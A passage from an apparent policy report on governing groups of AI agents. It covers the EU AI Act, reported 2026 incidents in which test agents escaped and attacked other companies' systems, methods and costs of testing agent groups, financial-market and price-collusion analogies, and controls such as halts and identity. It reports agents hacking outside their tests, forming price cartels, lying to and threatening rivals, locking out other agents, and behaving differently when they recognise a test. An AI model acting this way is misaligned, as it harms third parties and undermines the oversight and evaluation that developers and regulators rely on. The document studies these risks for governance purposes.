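Experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Bichler and colleagues showed that the design of a team, or of the software around a model, can change results greatly. The companies that build and use agents usually make these design choices, often after the model's provider has finished its assessment. Under the Code, the provider explains its assumptions about how others will build the model into systems and records how they have done so, as far as it knows.

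Most of these choices may not matter much for severe risks. Goemans and colleagues concede that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do, and that it may be neither feasible nor useful to make all their developers follow frontier safety practices. They are concerned about the exceptions. Building a better team of agents costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy a published design. They think the company that builds a system much more capable than its base model is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility for managing the risk.

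### The companies' own frameworks

The Code requires each signatory to have a safety framework, and the leading developers had published theirs before the Code existed. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of its comparison of AI developers, lists the framework versions in force in November 2025.

| Company | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
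| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |

In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues wrote that interactions between agents may produce gains and wider effects "not foreseen in current risk management frameworks". Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, so this is partly an admission about their own employer's framework and weaker evidence about the other two frameworks. The paper does not compare the frameworks threshold by threshold, and it cites a 2023 edition of Anthropic's policy. It supports the view that developers did not design their frameworks with groups of agents in mind, but does not establish that no threshold could apply to a group. Later versions of the frameworks may also treat groups differently.

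The same paper concedes that frameworks are robust "to an extent", which makes sense if a threshold describes a result without specifying how many agents produce it. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended company network. If evaluators let the model start copies of itself and divide the work among them, the score will reflect what the copies can do together. A framework can therefore cover groups that its own developer can build and test. It is much harder for a framework to cover what Goemans and colleagues call *diffusion effects*, which come from the widespread use of many AI systems, such as a failure that cascades through a financial market full of agents. No developer can reproduce that failure before release, because it depends on the agents other people are running.

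Developers can revise their frameworks without waiting for a change in the law. Signatories must reassess theirs at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are not acceptable. In the review, they must consider how people are expected to use their models over the following year. A company that expects its customers to run large teams of agents would struggle to justify reviewing only single agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would expand its evaluations of interaction, which suggests that it had not tested interaction enough before.

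### The EU's response to the 2026 incidents

The first test of the model duties concerns the attack by OpenAI's agents and incidents at Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July 2026 that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The next day, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission before going public. An official said the Commission might follow up more formally.

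The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later. By early September, the Commission had taken its first regulatory step under the Act by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, and it was working on the incidents with the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to MLex (2026). By then, a further incident had emerged, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website.

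Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) wrote in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In a speech that month, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Uuk reports that in November the Commission also asked the two companies how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices, and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

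The Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

#### Whether internal testing is exempt

The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111* page, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model.

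The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear whether an internal test becomes a real-world one when agents accidentally escape, as OpenAI's did into Hugging Face's systems. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case individually. Lagodinsky, who helped to negotiate the Act, objected that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers will need to update the Act if the exemption does cover models that escape. Uuk argues that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

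The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market fits them poorly. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version without some of the usual safeguards, which customers could not buy, but the Code's definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.

The Code also covers more of a model's development than the Act would if the exemption were read broadly. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. "Use" includes use by the signatory itself as well as by others. But the Code cannot widen the Act, because it is only a way to show compliance with duties the Act already imposes. Bloomberg's sources suggest, consistent with the Code, that the incidents could count as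 failures of risk assessment during internal research.

#### What an investigation could achieve

Lawyers also disagree about the AI Office's powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that the office cannot keep models off the European market and that fines are its strongest enforcement tool. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers, and an open letter described by Uuk urges the Commission to be ready to remove models from the market. Scannell's claim is stronger as a practical point than as a legal one, since a model may remain available online even after a regulator orders its removal. A recall would also not affect a research model that was never on sale.

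None of the questions reported so far is specifically about contact between agents, although those about security and monitoring could cover it. Such contact would matter in a case about OpenAI's risk assessment. OpenAI could argue that nobody expected agents in separate tests to find one another and work together, but some of its staff had already seen agents using a message board in May.

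## Whether testing agents in groups can fill the gap

A test of a group helps a developer only if the result also applies to groups that nobody has tested. The extension view relies on this, and so does OpenAI's plan to evaluate interaction more after the July incident. Evaluators already know how to build a good test of one group. But an agent may end up in any of a huge number of groups, so evaluators have to choose their tests carefully or restrict the groups that can form.

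### Building a group test

Suppose the developer of the restaurant-booking assistant wants to find out before release whether a thousand copies will leave a town's tables empty. Evaluators would first choose a measure of harm for the whole group. They might count the tables that sit empty on Friday night even though somebody wanted them. Counting broken rules would miss the problem, because no assistant breaks one.

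Evaluators also have to check the right evidence. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes a privacy test called AgentLeak, in which auditors who read only a team's final output missed 41.7 per cent of violations because the agents were also leaking data in messages to one another. In Colosseum, a test of secret collusion within teams, evaluators had to measure how far the outcome fell short of the best one available, because having a language model judge the agents' behaviour was not enough.

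Group tests that rely on a single measure can be misleading. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a computer game. With older models, the agents' code changes often conflicted, and few reached the finished program. With two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most changes did. This looked like better teamwork, but a second measure showed that the newer models' agents mostly avoided working on the same files.

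Next, the evaluators choose the group's members. A town full of copies of one assistant is the easiest to simulate, but copies behave alike. When 30 agents started on the game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. A more realistic town would include rival companies' assistants and people who book by phone. It might also include a hostile participant, such as one that books tables to resell them. To test how agents cope with deception, Anthropic gave one agent four scripted informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and scored the 10 to 15 decisions the agent made based on their reports.

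The assistants in the booking test exchange no messages, so its topology consists of shared tables. Evaluators should list public information as well as private channels. In one of Anthropic's pricing games, sellers colluded through a private channel. When the researchers removed it, the sellers used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

A test has to run long enough for the harm to develop and for others to respond. A booking test needs at least a week, and probably several, to show whether restaurants start asking for deposits. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages, then watched for four hours. In some runs with its Mythos models, one agent locked the others out but later reversed this and agreed to a truce. A shorter test might have recorded only the lockout. In the July incident, the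 attack on Hugging Face became the group's main activity more than two days after the first note.

#### A fair baseline

To learn what interaction adds, evaluators compare the group with agents doing the same work alone:

effect of interaction = average harm in the group − average harm without interaction.

Anthropic used such a baseline in a test where four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models tested were right in only 17 to 36 per cent, so the single agent's score predicted the groups' scores poorly.

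A poorly chosen baseline can make a group of agents look more effective than it is. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, mentioned earlier, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore appears three times as effective, with 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens against 3.2. But the independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the group's discoveries were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods performed about equally well.

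#### Repeating the run

Evaluators then repeat the whole run, because a run with a thousand agents that influence one another is only one observation of a group. Anthropic ran its conflicting-orders test 120 times per model. If an outcome occurs in half of all runs, that is enough to estimate its rate to within about 9 percentage points.

Results from smaller samples are less certain. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated business runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten.

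Evaluators should also report the worst runs. If 99 runs cause no loss and one causes a loss of €1 million, the average loss is €10,000, the same as if every run had cost €10,000. A regulator would probably treat those two results very differently.

### The number of possible groups

Suppose an agent may meet ten kinds of agent, in groups of five. Kinds can repeat and order does not matter, so the number of possible mixes is

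C(10 + 5 − 1, 5) = C(14, 5) = 2,002.

Five labelled agents have 5 × 4 = 20 possible one-way links. Each link is either present or absent, which gives

2^20 = 1,048,576 topologies.

Some combinations of mix and topology are duplicates, because swapping two identical agents changes nothing. Removing the duplicates leaves about 881 million distinct arrangements. At one per second, testing each once would take 28 years. The count excludes differences in instructions and run length, and groups larger than five.

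Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. A small run that produces a million tokens therefore costs $40, plus the cost of input tokens. By the rule given earlier, evaluators need about 300 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that a group causes serious harm in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. The output tokens for those runs would cost about $12,000 per arrangement.

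Large groups cost far more. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) puts the cost of one project with 16 agents at $20,000. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The team produced about 2 billion tokens, which would cost $80,000 at the list price, so 300 such runs would cost $24 million. Hardware is another obstacle. When the agents shared a single machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

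### Making the task smaller

Evaluators don't need to test all 881 million arrangements. Many topologies are similar enough to group into a few classes, such as no links, a chain, a ring, a star and a full mesh, and evaluators can test one example of each.

Testers can also reduce the number of mixes. Software testers often check every pair of settings instead of every combination, on the theory that most faults involve only one or two settings. With ten kinds of agent, six well-chosen groups of five can include each of the 45 pairs at least once. Adding a group of five identical agents for each kind brings the total to 16 groups. This method could miss a harm that requires three particular kinds of agent, and it is not yet clear how common such harms are.

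The table shows the effect of these shortcuts. Its last three rows leave out which agent takes which position, although that can matter, for instance at the centre of a star.

| What evaluators test | Arrangements | Output cost of 300 small runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Every mix of ten kinds in every topology | 881 million | $10.6 trillion |
| Every mix in five classes of topology | 10,010 | $120 million |
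| 16 chosen mixes in five classes of topology | 80 | $960,000 |
| Every mix of three approved kinds in one topology | 21 | $252,000 |

The approach in the last row restricts the groups instead of sampling them. If a company lets its agent work only with three approved kinds of agent, in one topology, evaluators can test every mix. The company has to enforce the restriction after release.

#### Searching for the worst case

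Evaluators can also deliberately search for harmful arrangements of agents. They might add a hostile agent or another communication channel, keep the changes that increase the harm, and build on them. If the worst arrangement they find after a serious search does little damage, that is better evidence of safety than finding little damage in the same number of random tests.

BAD-ACTS, one of the benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tests a bad case by planting a compromised agent in a team. The agent got others to carry out harmful actions in 3 to 53 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the team's design. Developers would learn less from worst-case tests of agents that may interact with anyone, because some imaginable group will almost always cause serious harm.

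#### Releasing in stages

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation to deployment, and gradually increasing exposure to possible harm. They would combine simulations, data from real use, comparisons with baselines, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), because they do not think any one method is reliable enough alone.

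The booking company might begin with a simulated town, continue with a closely monitored pilot of 50 users in a real one, and then expand. If the real town has 3,000 tables and each assistant holds three, the pilot would tie up only 150, and probably nobody would complain. An evaluator who counted only complaints would conclude that the product was safe, but counting holds could reveal that a thousand users would be enough to hold every table. Such forecasts are essential when harms appear suddenly above some number of agents, because each stage may look fine until the last.

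Staging also requires someone who can halt the expansion. Reid and colleagues accept that testing before deployment has fundamental limits even where one organisation controls every agent.

### What existing benchmarks cover

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (May 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine focus mainly on multi-agent risks, the most for any of the review's ten risk categories. They cover collusion, fraud, leaks of private data, and attacks through compromised agents.

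The nine are much more alike in method than in subject. All run agents in simplified, isolated settings with a restricted set of tools. Six measure only safety, so a team that refused to work could get a perfect score. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026. None tests failures that cascade from agent to agent in real deployments, or coordination that develops there over a long period. The July group formed through such long-term coordination.

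The isolated settings may make agents look safer than they are, since the more realistic benchmarks in the review tend to report more unsafe behaviour. But several of the nine plant an attacker, so their failure rates do not measure how often ordinary teams fail. Some results are also very old. PsySafe, which gives agents hostile personality traits and measures how far dangerous behaviour spreads, used GPT-3.5.

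SafeAgents has the most useful design for judging single-agent evaluation, because it compares teams with lone agents on existing safety tests. On one set of coding tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time against a lone agent and 83.7 per cent against a team with a central coordinator. A developer who had tested only the lone agent would have underestimated the team's risk, but would already have known the agent was unsafe.

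The choice of benchmark can also determine which model looks safest. When the researchers ran twelve models on four of the single-agent benchmarks, the rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. A regulator might therefore learn very little from requiring "a multi-agent test" without specifying which one.

### What developers and government institutes test

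Developers describe their safety tests of new models in reports called system cards. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation in them: some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

Vending-Bench Arena has produced a result that a developer could act on. Claude models in the Arena lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8's good behaviour did not carry over to other business simulations, where Andon Labs recorded 4 cartels in 12 runs. Of three models in the Arena, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion.

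Anthropic's August experiments are broader, but they used only versions of Claude. The company expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and developers. Its thousand-agent run measured whether the team could complete a proof, so it provides evidence about capability and working within strict controls, but not about the harm such a team might do elsewhere.

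Groups of agents may be getting more attention. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2, has a section titled "The Anti-Swarm", followed by one titled "UK AISI Testing", after the UK AI Security Institute. The institute made its best-known finding about groups, the contact between copies of Mythos 5 described earlier, by accident. In Australia, Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in method that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

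### Predicting a population or setting limits

However well evaluators choose their groups, an agent on the open internet will meet agents that did not exist when it was tested. Those agents may also adapt to it after its release. Anderson similarly argues that single-agent tests cannot show how a swarm would evolve. Testing one swarm provides only slightly more evidence than those tests about how another would evolve.

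Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 per cent. As cheema objects, Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The problem could be worse in groups, because one agent that recognises the test can tell the others.

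Supporters of group testing can reply that a test does not have to predict the population. A lift manufacturer cannot foresee who will ride in its lift, but it can test the lift and post a maximum load. Similarly, a developer could state that its agent is safe in groups of up to 50, with approved partners and no access to payments, and require a new test before anyone exceeds those limits. Martin's thousand agents worked under limits of this kind, with no internet access and a program that checked each command before it ran.

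This reply is convincing when someone can enforce the limits. Otherwise, separate limits may not add up to a safe total. Suppose tests show that the town copes as long as assistants hold no more than 600 of its 3,000 tables. If one company supplies all the assistants, it can cap its holds at 600. If four companies each run the same test and adopt that cap, together they can hold 2,400 tables without any of them exceeding it. The safe cap for each would be 150, but a company can work that out only if it knows about the other three.

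Developers also need to set the threshold for a limit in advance. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did not specify what score on its biological tests would have triggered stricter safeguards, and group tests could easily have the same weakness. Developers should also expect to revise their limits. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

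### Testing agents from different firms

A platform where several firms' agents meet could require a joint test before admitting an agent. Each firm would give the operator remote access to its agent, so the operator could observe how the agents behave together without seeing any firm's model or instructions. But an operator that earns a fee on every transaction has a reason to keep the test easy, and competing sellers may not want the operator to study their pricing. An independent evaluator or a public institute could run the test instead and publish only the results for the group.

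On the open internet, no operator can require a test. A public institute or standards body could still maintain a library of test partners, including careless and hostile ones, that any developer could run its agent against. Some of the partners would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their agents specifically to do well against them. Such a library would make different firms' results comparable, but occasional joint tests would still be worthwhile because the library would not show what happens when the firms' real agents meet.

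Test results would quickly go out of date as firms update their agents. If ten firms each update their agent once a month, one of the ten changes about every three days. Repeating every test that often is unrealistic, but the evaluator could test a small set of groups after each update and run the full programme only after major changes.

Joint tests of very capable agents could also cause the kind of incident they are meant to prevent. The organiser would need at least the protections that Martin describes, including a separate sandbox for each agent, a single controlled gateway between the sandboxes and everything else, and a monitor that reviews every action. Anthropic could set these up alone because all the agents were its own. Rival firms would first have to agree on who would run the monitor and who may read the records.

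## Who can act when nobody controls the whole

Financial regulators and competition authorities have long dealt with programs that have different owners and react to one another. A stock exchange can stop all trading on its own market, although it owns none of the programs that trade there. A competition authority can't stop a market this way, and it usually has to show that companies coordinated before it can punish them. AI agents that meet on the open internet have no equivalent of an exchange that can stop them all, so for now anyone trying to limit their joint effects is in a position closer to the competition authority's.

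### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. The main indices then dropped another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

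At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. For an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that way took more than five hours, while the new program sold the same number in 20 minutes.

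High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. These traders avoid large holdings, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose, even though much of that volume was the same contracts going back and forth. Under its 9 per cent rule, the program had to sell about 2,430 more contracts in response to those 27,000 trades, about 12 times the number the high-frequency traders had added to their holdings.

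At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, at more than twice the earlier pace, while prices rose rapidly. Its selling alone was therefore not enough to push prices down, and the crash also depended on how other traders responded.

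A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause protected its own firm, but so many firms paused or withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders then went through at placeholder prices that nobody had meant to trade at, as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades that evening.

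Using records of individual trades, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) argued in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available buy orders ahead of slower traders. In a later version for the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' purchases and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before. A regulator who had studied the traders' programs earlier that week could have predicted how they would behave on 6 May, but not that the market would crash.

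The causes remain in dispute. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account had not convinced everyone in the industry. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, argue that the usual link between the prices of the futures contract and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

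### Trading rules for firms and for markets

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive of 2014 (MiFID II) regulates trading algorithms at two levels. Article 17 applies to the trading firm, which must test and monitor its algorithms, limit what they can trade, and prevent them from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. The firm must also notify regulators that it uses algorithms to trade.

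Article 48 applies to exchanges, which must be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply within a short time, reject orders that exceed set limits on size or price, and slow the flow of orders if their systems might overload. They must also require members to test their algorithms and provide a place to test them. Members must label algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm that produced each one. If an important exchange halts trading, regulators can coordinate on whether other exchanges should halt too.

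Article 17 resembles single-agent evaluation, although it requires each firm to consider its effect on the market. Most AI agents have no equivalent of Article 48, under which one organisation sees every order, knows which program sent it and can stop all orders.

Halts have a mixed record. The five-second pause in 2010 came just before the recovery, but it did not prevent the collapse in individual shares. The existing US market-wide halts never took effect that day, according to an extract from the official findings in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The SEC and the exchanges responded by introducing pauses in trading for any single share whose price moved too far.

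Under those limits, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times on 24 August 2015. Some funds still traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not price a fund properly while trading in its holdings was paused. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide trading halt for stocks and abandoned it within a week. The halt had closed the market early on two of its first four days, and investors may have rushed to sell before trading stopped.

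Controls on firms can also fail. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a trading algorithm, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which later fined the bank. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and several European share indices fell briefly.

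These cases suggest that a halt can interrupt a spiral but cannot prevent the first fall, and can cause trouble elsewhere. It is hard to measure how much the halts helped, because nobody can rerun those days without them. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, which makes traders respond together instead of racing one another.

### Higher prices without an agreement

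The best evidence that pricing algorithms have raised prices in a real market comes from German petrol stations. German law requires stations to report every price change, and the government makes the data available almost immediately. Assad and colleagues used these data to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. They treated a station as an adopter if several of these changes appeared at about the same time. Stations that buy such software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the economists used adoption across each brand to predict which of its stations would have the software, since head offices often decide whether to adopt it.

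Reid and colleagues then compared margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its wholesale cost. Adoption did not raise margins at stations with no nearby competitor. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. They estimated this increase at roughly 36 per cent. A station that had been earning 8 cents a litre would earn almost 3 cents more, which a driver paying €1.40 a litre might not notice.

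If the software had simply judged demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern therefore suggests that the gains came from interaction, as in Keppo and colleagues' laboratory experiments. The German evidence is limited because the economists inferred adoption from behaviour, so they may have misclassified some stations, and because the software was much simpler than today's AI agents.

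#### Why prosecution is difficult

EU competition law prohibits agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. It does not prohibit a fuel station from independently deciding to match a rival's higher price. According to the Belgian legal site Lexgo, purely parallel conduct is not unlawful in itself but is hard to distinguish from illegal price signalling. An authority needs evidence of contact or a common plan, and two programs that learn from public prices may leave no evidence of either. Similar prices can also have an innocent cause, such as a rise in the cost of oil.

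Companies that coordinate through a shared system are easier to catch. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking platform told travel agencies in a message that it would cap their online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities could presume an agency took part in the coordination if it knew about the message and did not distance itself. The case depended on that message, whereas the software in the German fuel market only had to watch posted prices.

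Germany's competition authority has had a more direct power since 2023. After investigating a sector, it can order changes if competition is failing seriously and persistently, even when no company has broken the law. This is closer to what is needed to address harms from interaction, because the authority can judge the market as a whole.

The public fuel data allowed economists to discover the problem, but they also let each station's software track its rivals' prices. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices rose much less when only one of the two sellers could see the other's past prices. A regulator may therefore want companies to report prices to an authority without immediately showing them to each other, although drivers would then find it harder to compare stations.

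#### The French opinion on AI agents

In *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, considered what AI agents might change. At the time, French consumers could already ask AI agents for product recommendations, but agents that complete purchases were not yet available to them.

The Autorité de la concurrence reports in its announcement, *AI agents*, that some of the organisations it consulted were worried about collusion between algorithms. The authority agrees that this could happen if agents begin to negotiate prices. It recommends that public bodies first enforce existing law fully and then try non-binding guidance, and that any new rules come from the EU. Most of those consulted also preferred stable rules, partly because the technology may have changed by the time new ones are written.

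This gives some support to the view that existing frameworks are sufficient. But it does not solve the German problem, because even a fully enforced ban on agreements has little effect where there is no agreement.

### Which controls are available, and to whom

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues mapped possible controls for groups of agents and identified who could apply each one. The three settings they considered differ most in what one company can do without others' consent.

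| Measure | Singular: one organisation governs all the agents | Federated: several organisations share rules | Open: no common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company links every agent to a named owner | A shared system links every agent to a member | Companies can adopt credentials voluntarily, but no widely trusted body issues them |
| Records | The company logs the whole chain of actions | Members sign their own records, which a shared system joins together | Each company can be sure only of its own records |
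| Limits | The company sets permissions and numbers | The platform enforces quotas, prices or delays | Each company can restrict its own agents |
| Halts | The company can stop every agent | The platform can pause activity on its own system | No one can halt activity across platforms |
| Incident data | The company can investigate internally | The agreement can require members to share reports | Sharing is voluntary |

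A company that has control may not use it well. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that a real list had existed and become corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them there had never been a list. The organisers could have stopped every agent or restored an earlier version of the files, but correcting the agents by message did not work.

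#### Identity and records

An agent's identity is useful only if it leads to someone who can answer for the agent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. If a reputation system counts each agent as an independent voice, one person can use many agents to post favorable reviews, which security specialists call a Sybil attack. Linking every agent to a verified person or company would let the system count all agents with the same owner as one voice.

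The technical standards for such credentials already exist, but agents lack an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to create one. The service would also need a way to cancel credentials. The usual solution is to issue short-lived credentials, which expire by themselves, but these work less well for agents that run for months.

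Better logging can supply a missing part of the chain, and better analysis may find the decisive step in a chain that is complete but very long. Sometimes, however, there is no decisive step. Investigators with a perfect log of the empty restaurants would see a thousand assistants each holding three tables, and could not identify any of them as the cause. They could still show the town how the harm arose, which somebody would need to know to write a better booking rule.

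#### Limits on what agents can do together

A booking platform could limit each diner to one held table, but the rule works only if the platform can tell which diner each assistant represents. Otherwise a diner could register three assistants and hold three tables as before, so limits like this often depend on identifying users.

Platforms can also slow agents down. Reid and colleagues imagine agents that move their users to whichever energy supplier is cheapest. When one supplier cuts its price, huge numbers of agents switch to it at once. The supplier then raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next one. A compulsory delay between deciding to switch and switching would weaken this cycle and give people time to react, but some households would pay the higher price for a little longer.

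In an open setting, a company that restrains its own agents may simply leave more for its competitors, as the imagined fishing captains did when they turned back. It can still protect itself. It can give an agent a narrow task, few tools and no power to make costly commitments, which reduces the harm the agent can do or suffer. Or it can let the agent do more, but only with partners that follow the same voluntary standards. Such standards could eventually protect a whole group, but not from agents whose owners never join.

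#### Halts

A company that wants to stop its agents must also stop any helpers they have launched. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown order pass automatically from an agent to its helpers, and that every helper have an expiry time in case the order never arrives. On a shared platform, the operator can slow or pause activity when agents use too much of a common resource. Reid and colleagues also advise operators to keep some trigger levels secret so that agents cannot exploit them. China's experience in 2016 supports this advice, because investors knew exactly how far prices had to fall before trading stopped.

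No comparable system exists across platforms. The operators have no forum for agreeing on a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other people's business. Financial regulators have been able to coordinate because exchanges are licensed and relatively few.

Stopping agents may also be more disruptive than stopping trades. A share order can usually wait five seconds, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may have booked a flight but no hotel, or shut down one server without starting its replacement. The trading firms' separate pauses in 2010 show that safety switches in many agents could also remove a service just when others need it most. Designers would have to decide what each agent should finish or undo before it stops.

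#### Shared incident data

Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain failures that have already attracted attention. Reid and colleagues point out that companies rarely publish the smaller failures they find internally, because they fear harm to their reputation, even though these failures are often the most useful for prevention. A platform's rules could require members to report such failures. Members would be more willing to do so if the reports went to a neutral body that removed names and commercial details.

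This measure would help the settings with the least control more than it might seem. The German fuel study was possible only because every station already had to report its prices. No one collects similar data on how many restaurant tables AI agents are holding.

### Liability when several companies contribute

Courts can act after a harm even if nobody could have prevented it, and the prospect of damages gives companies a reason to be careful. Srinivasan, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that current liability rules assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer and user. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not settle which defendant should pay when one company's agent hires a second company's agent, which then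 hires a third company's.

Older legal doctrines fit such chains badly. Product liability law covers manufacturers that build other firms' components into their products, but its rules depend on somebody having chosen the components in advance. An employer can be liable for people who act on its authority, but here perhaps nobody authorised the particular combination of agents. Courts can also hold several wrongdoers responsible for the same harm, if the victim can show what each contributed. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to require a verifiable identity for each agent and a record of every handover between agents, and to decide how companies share the cost.

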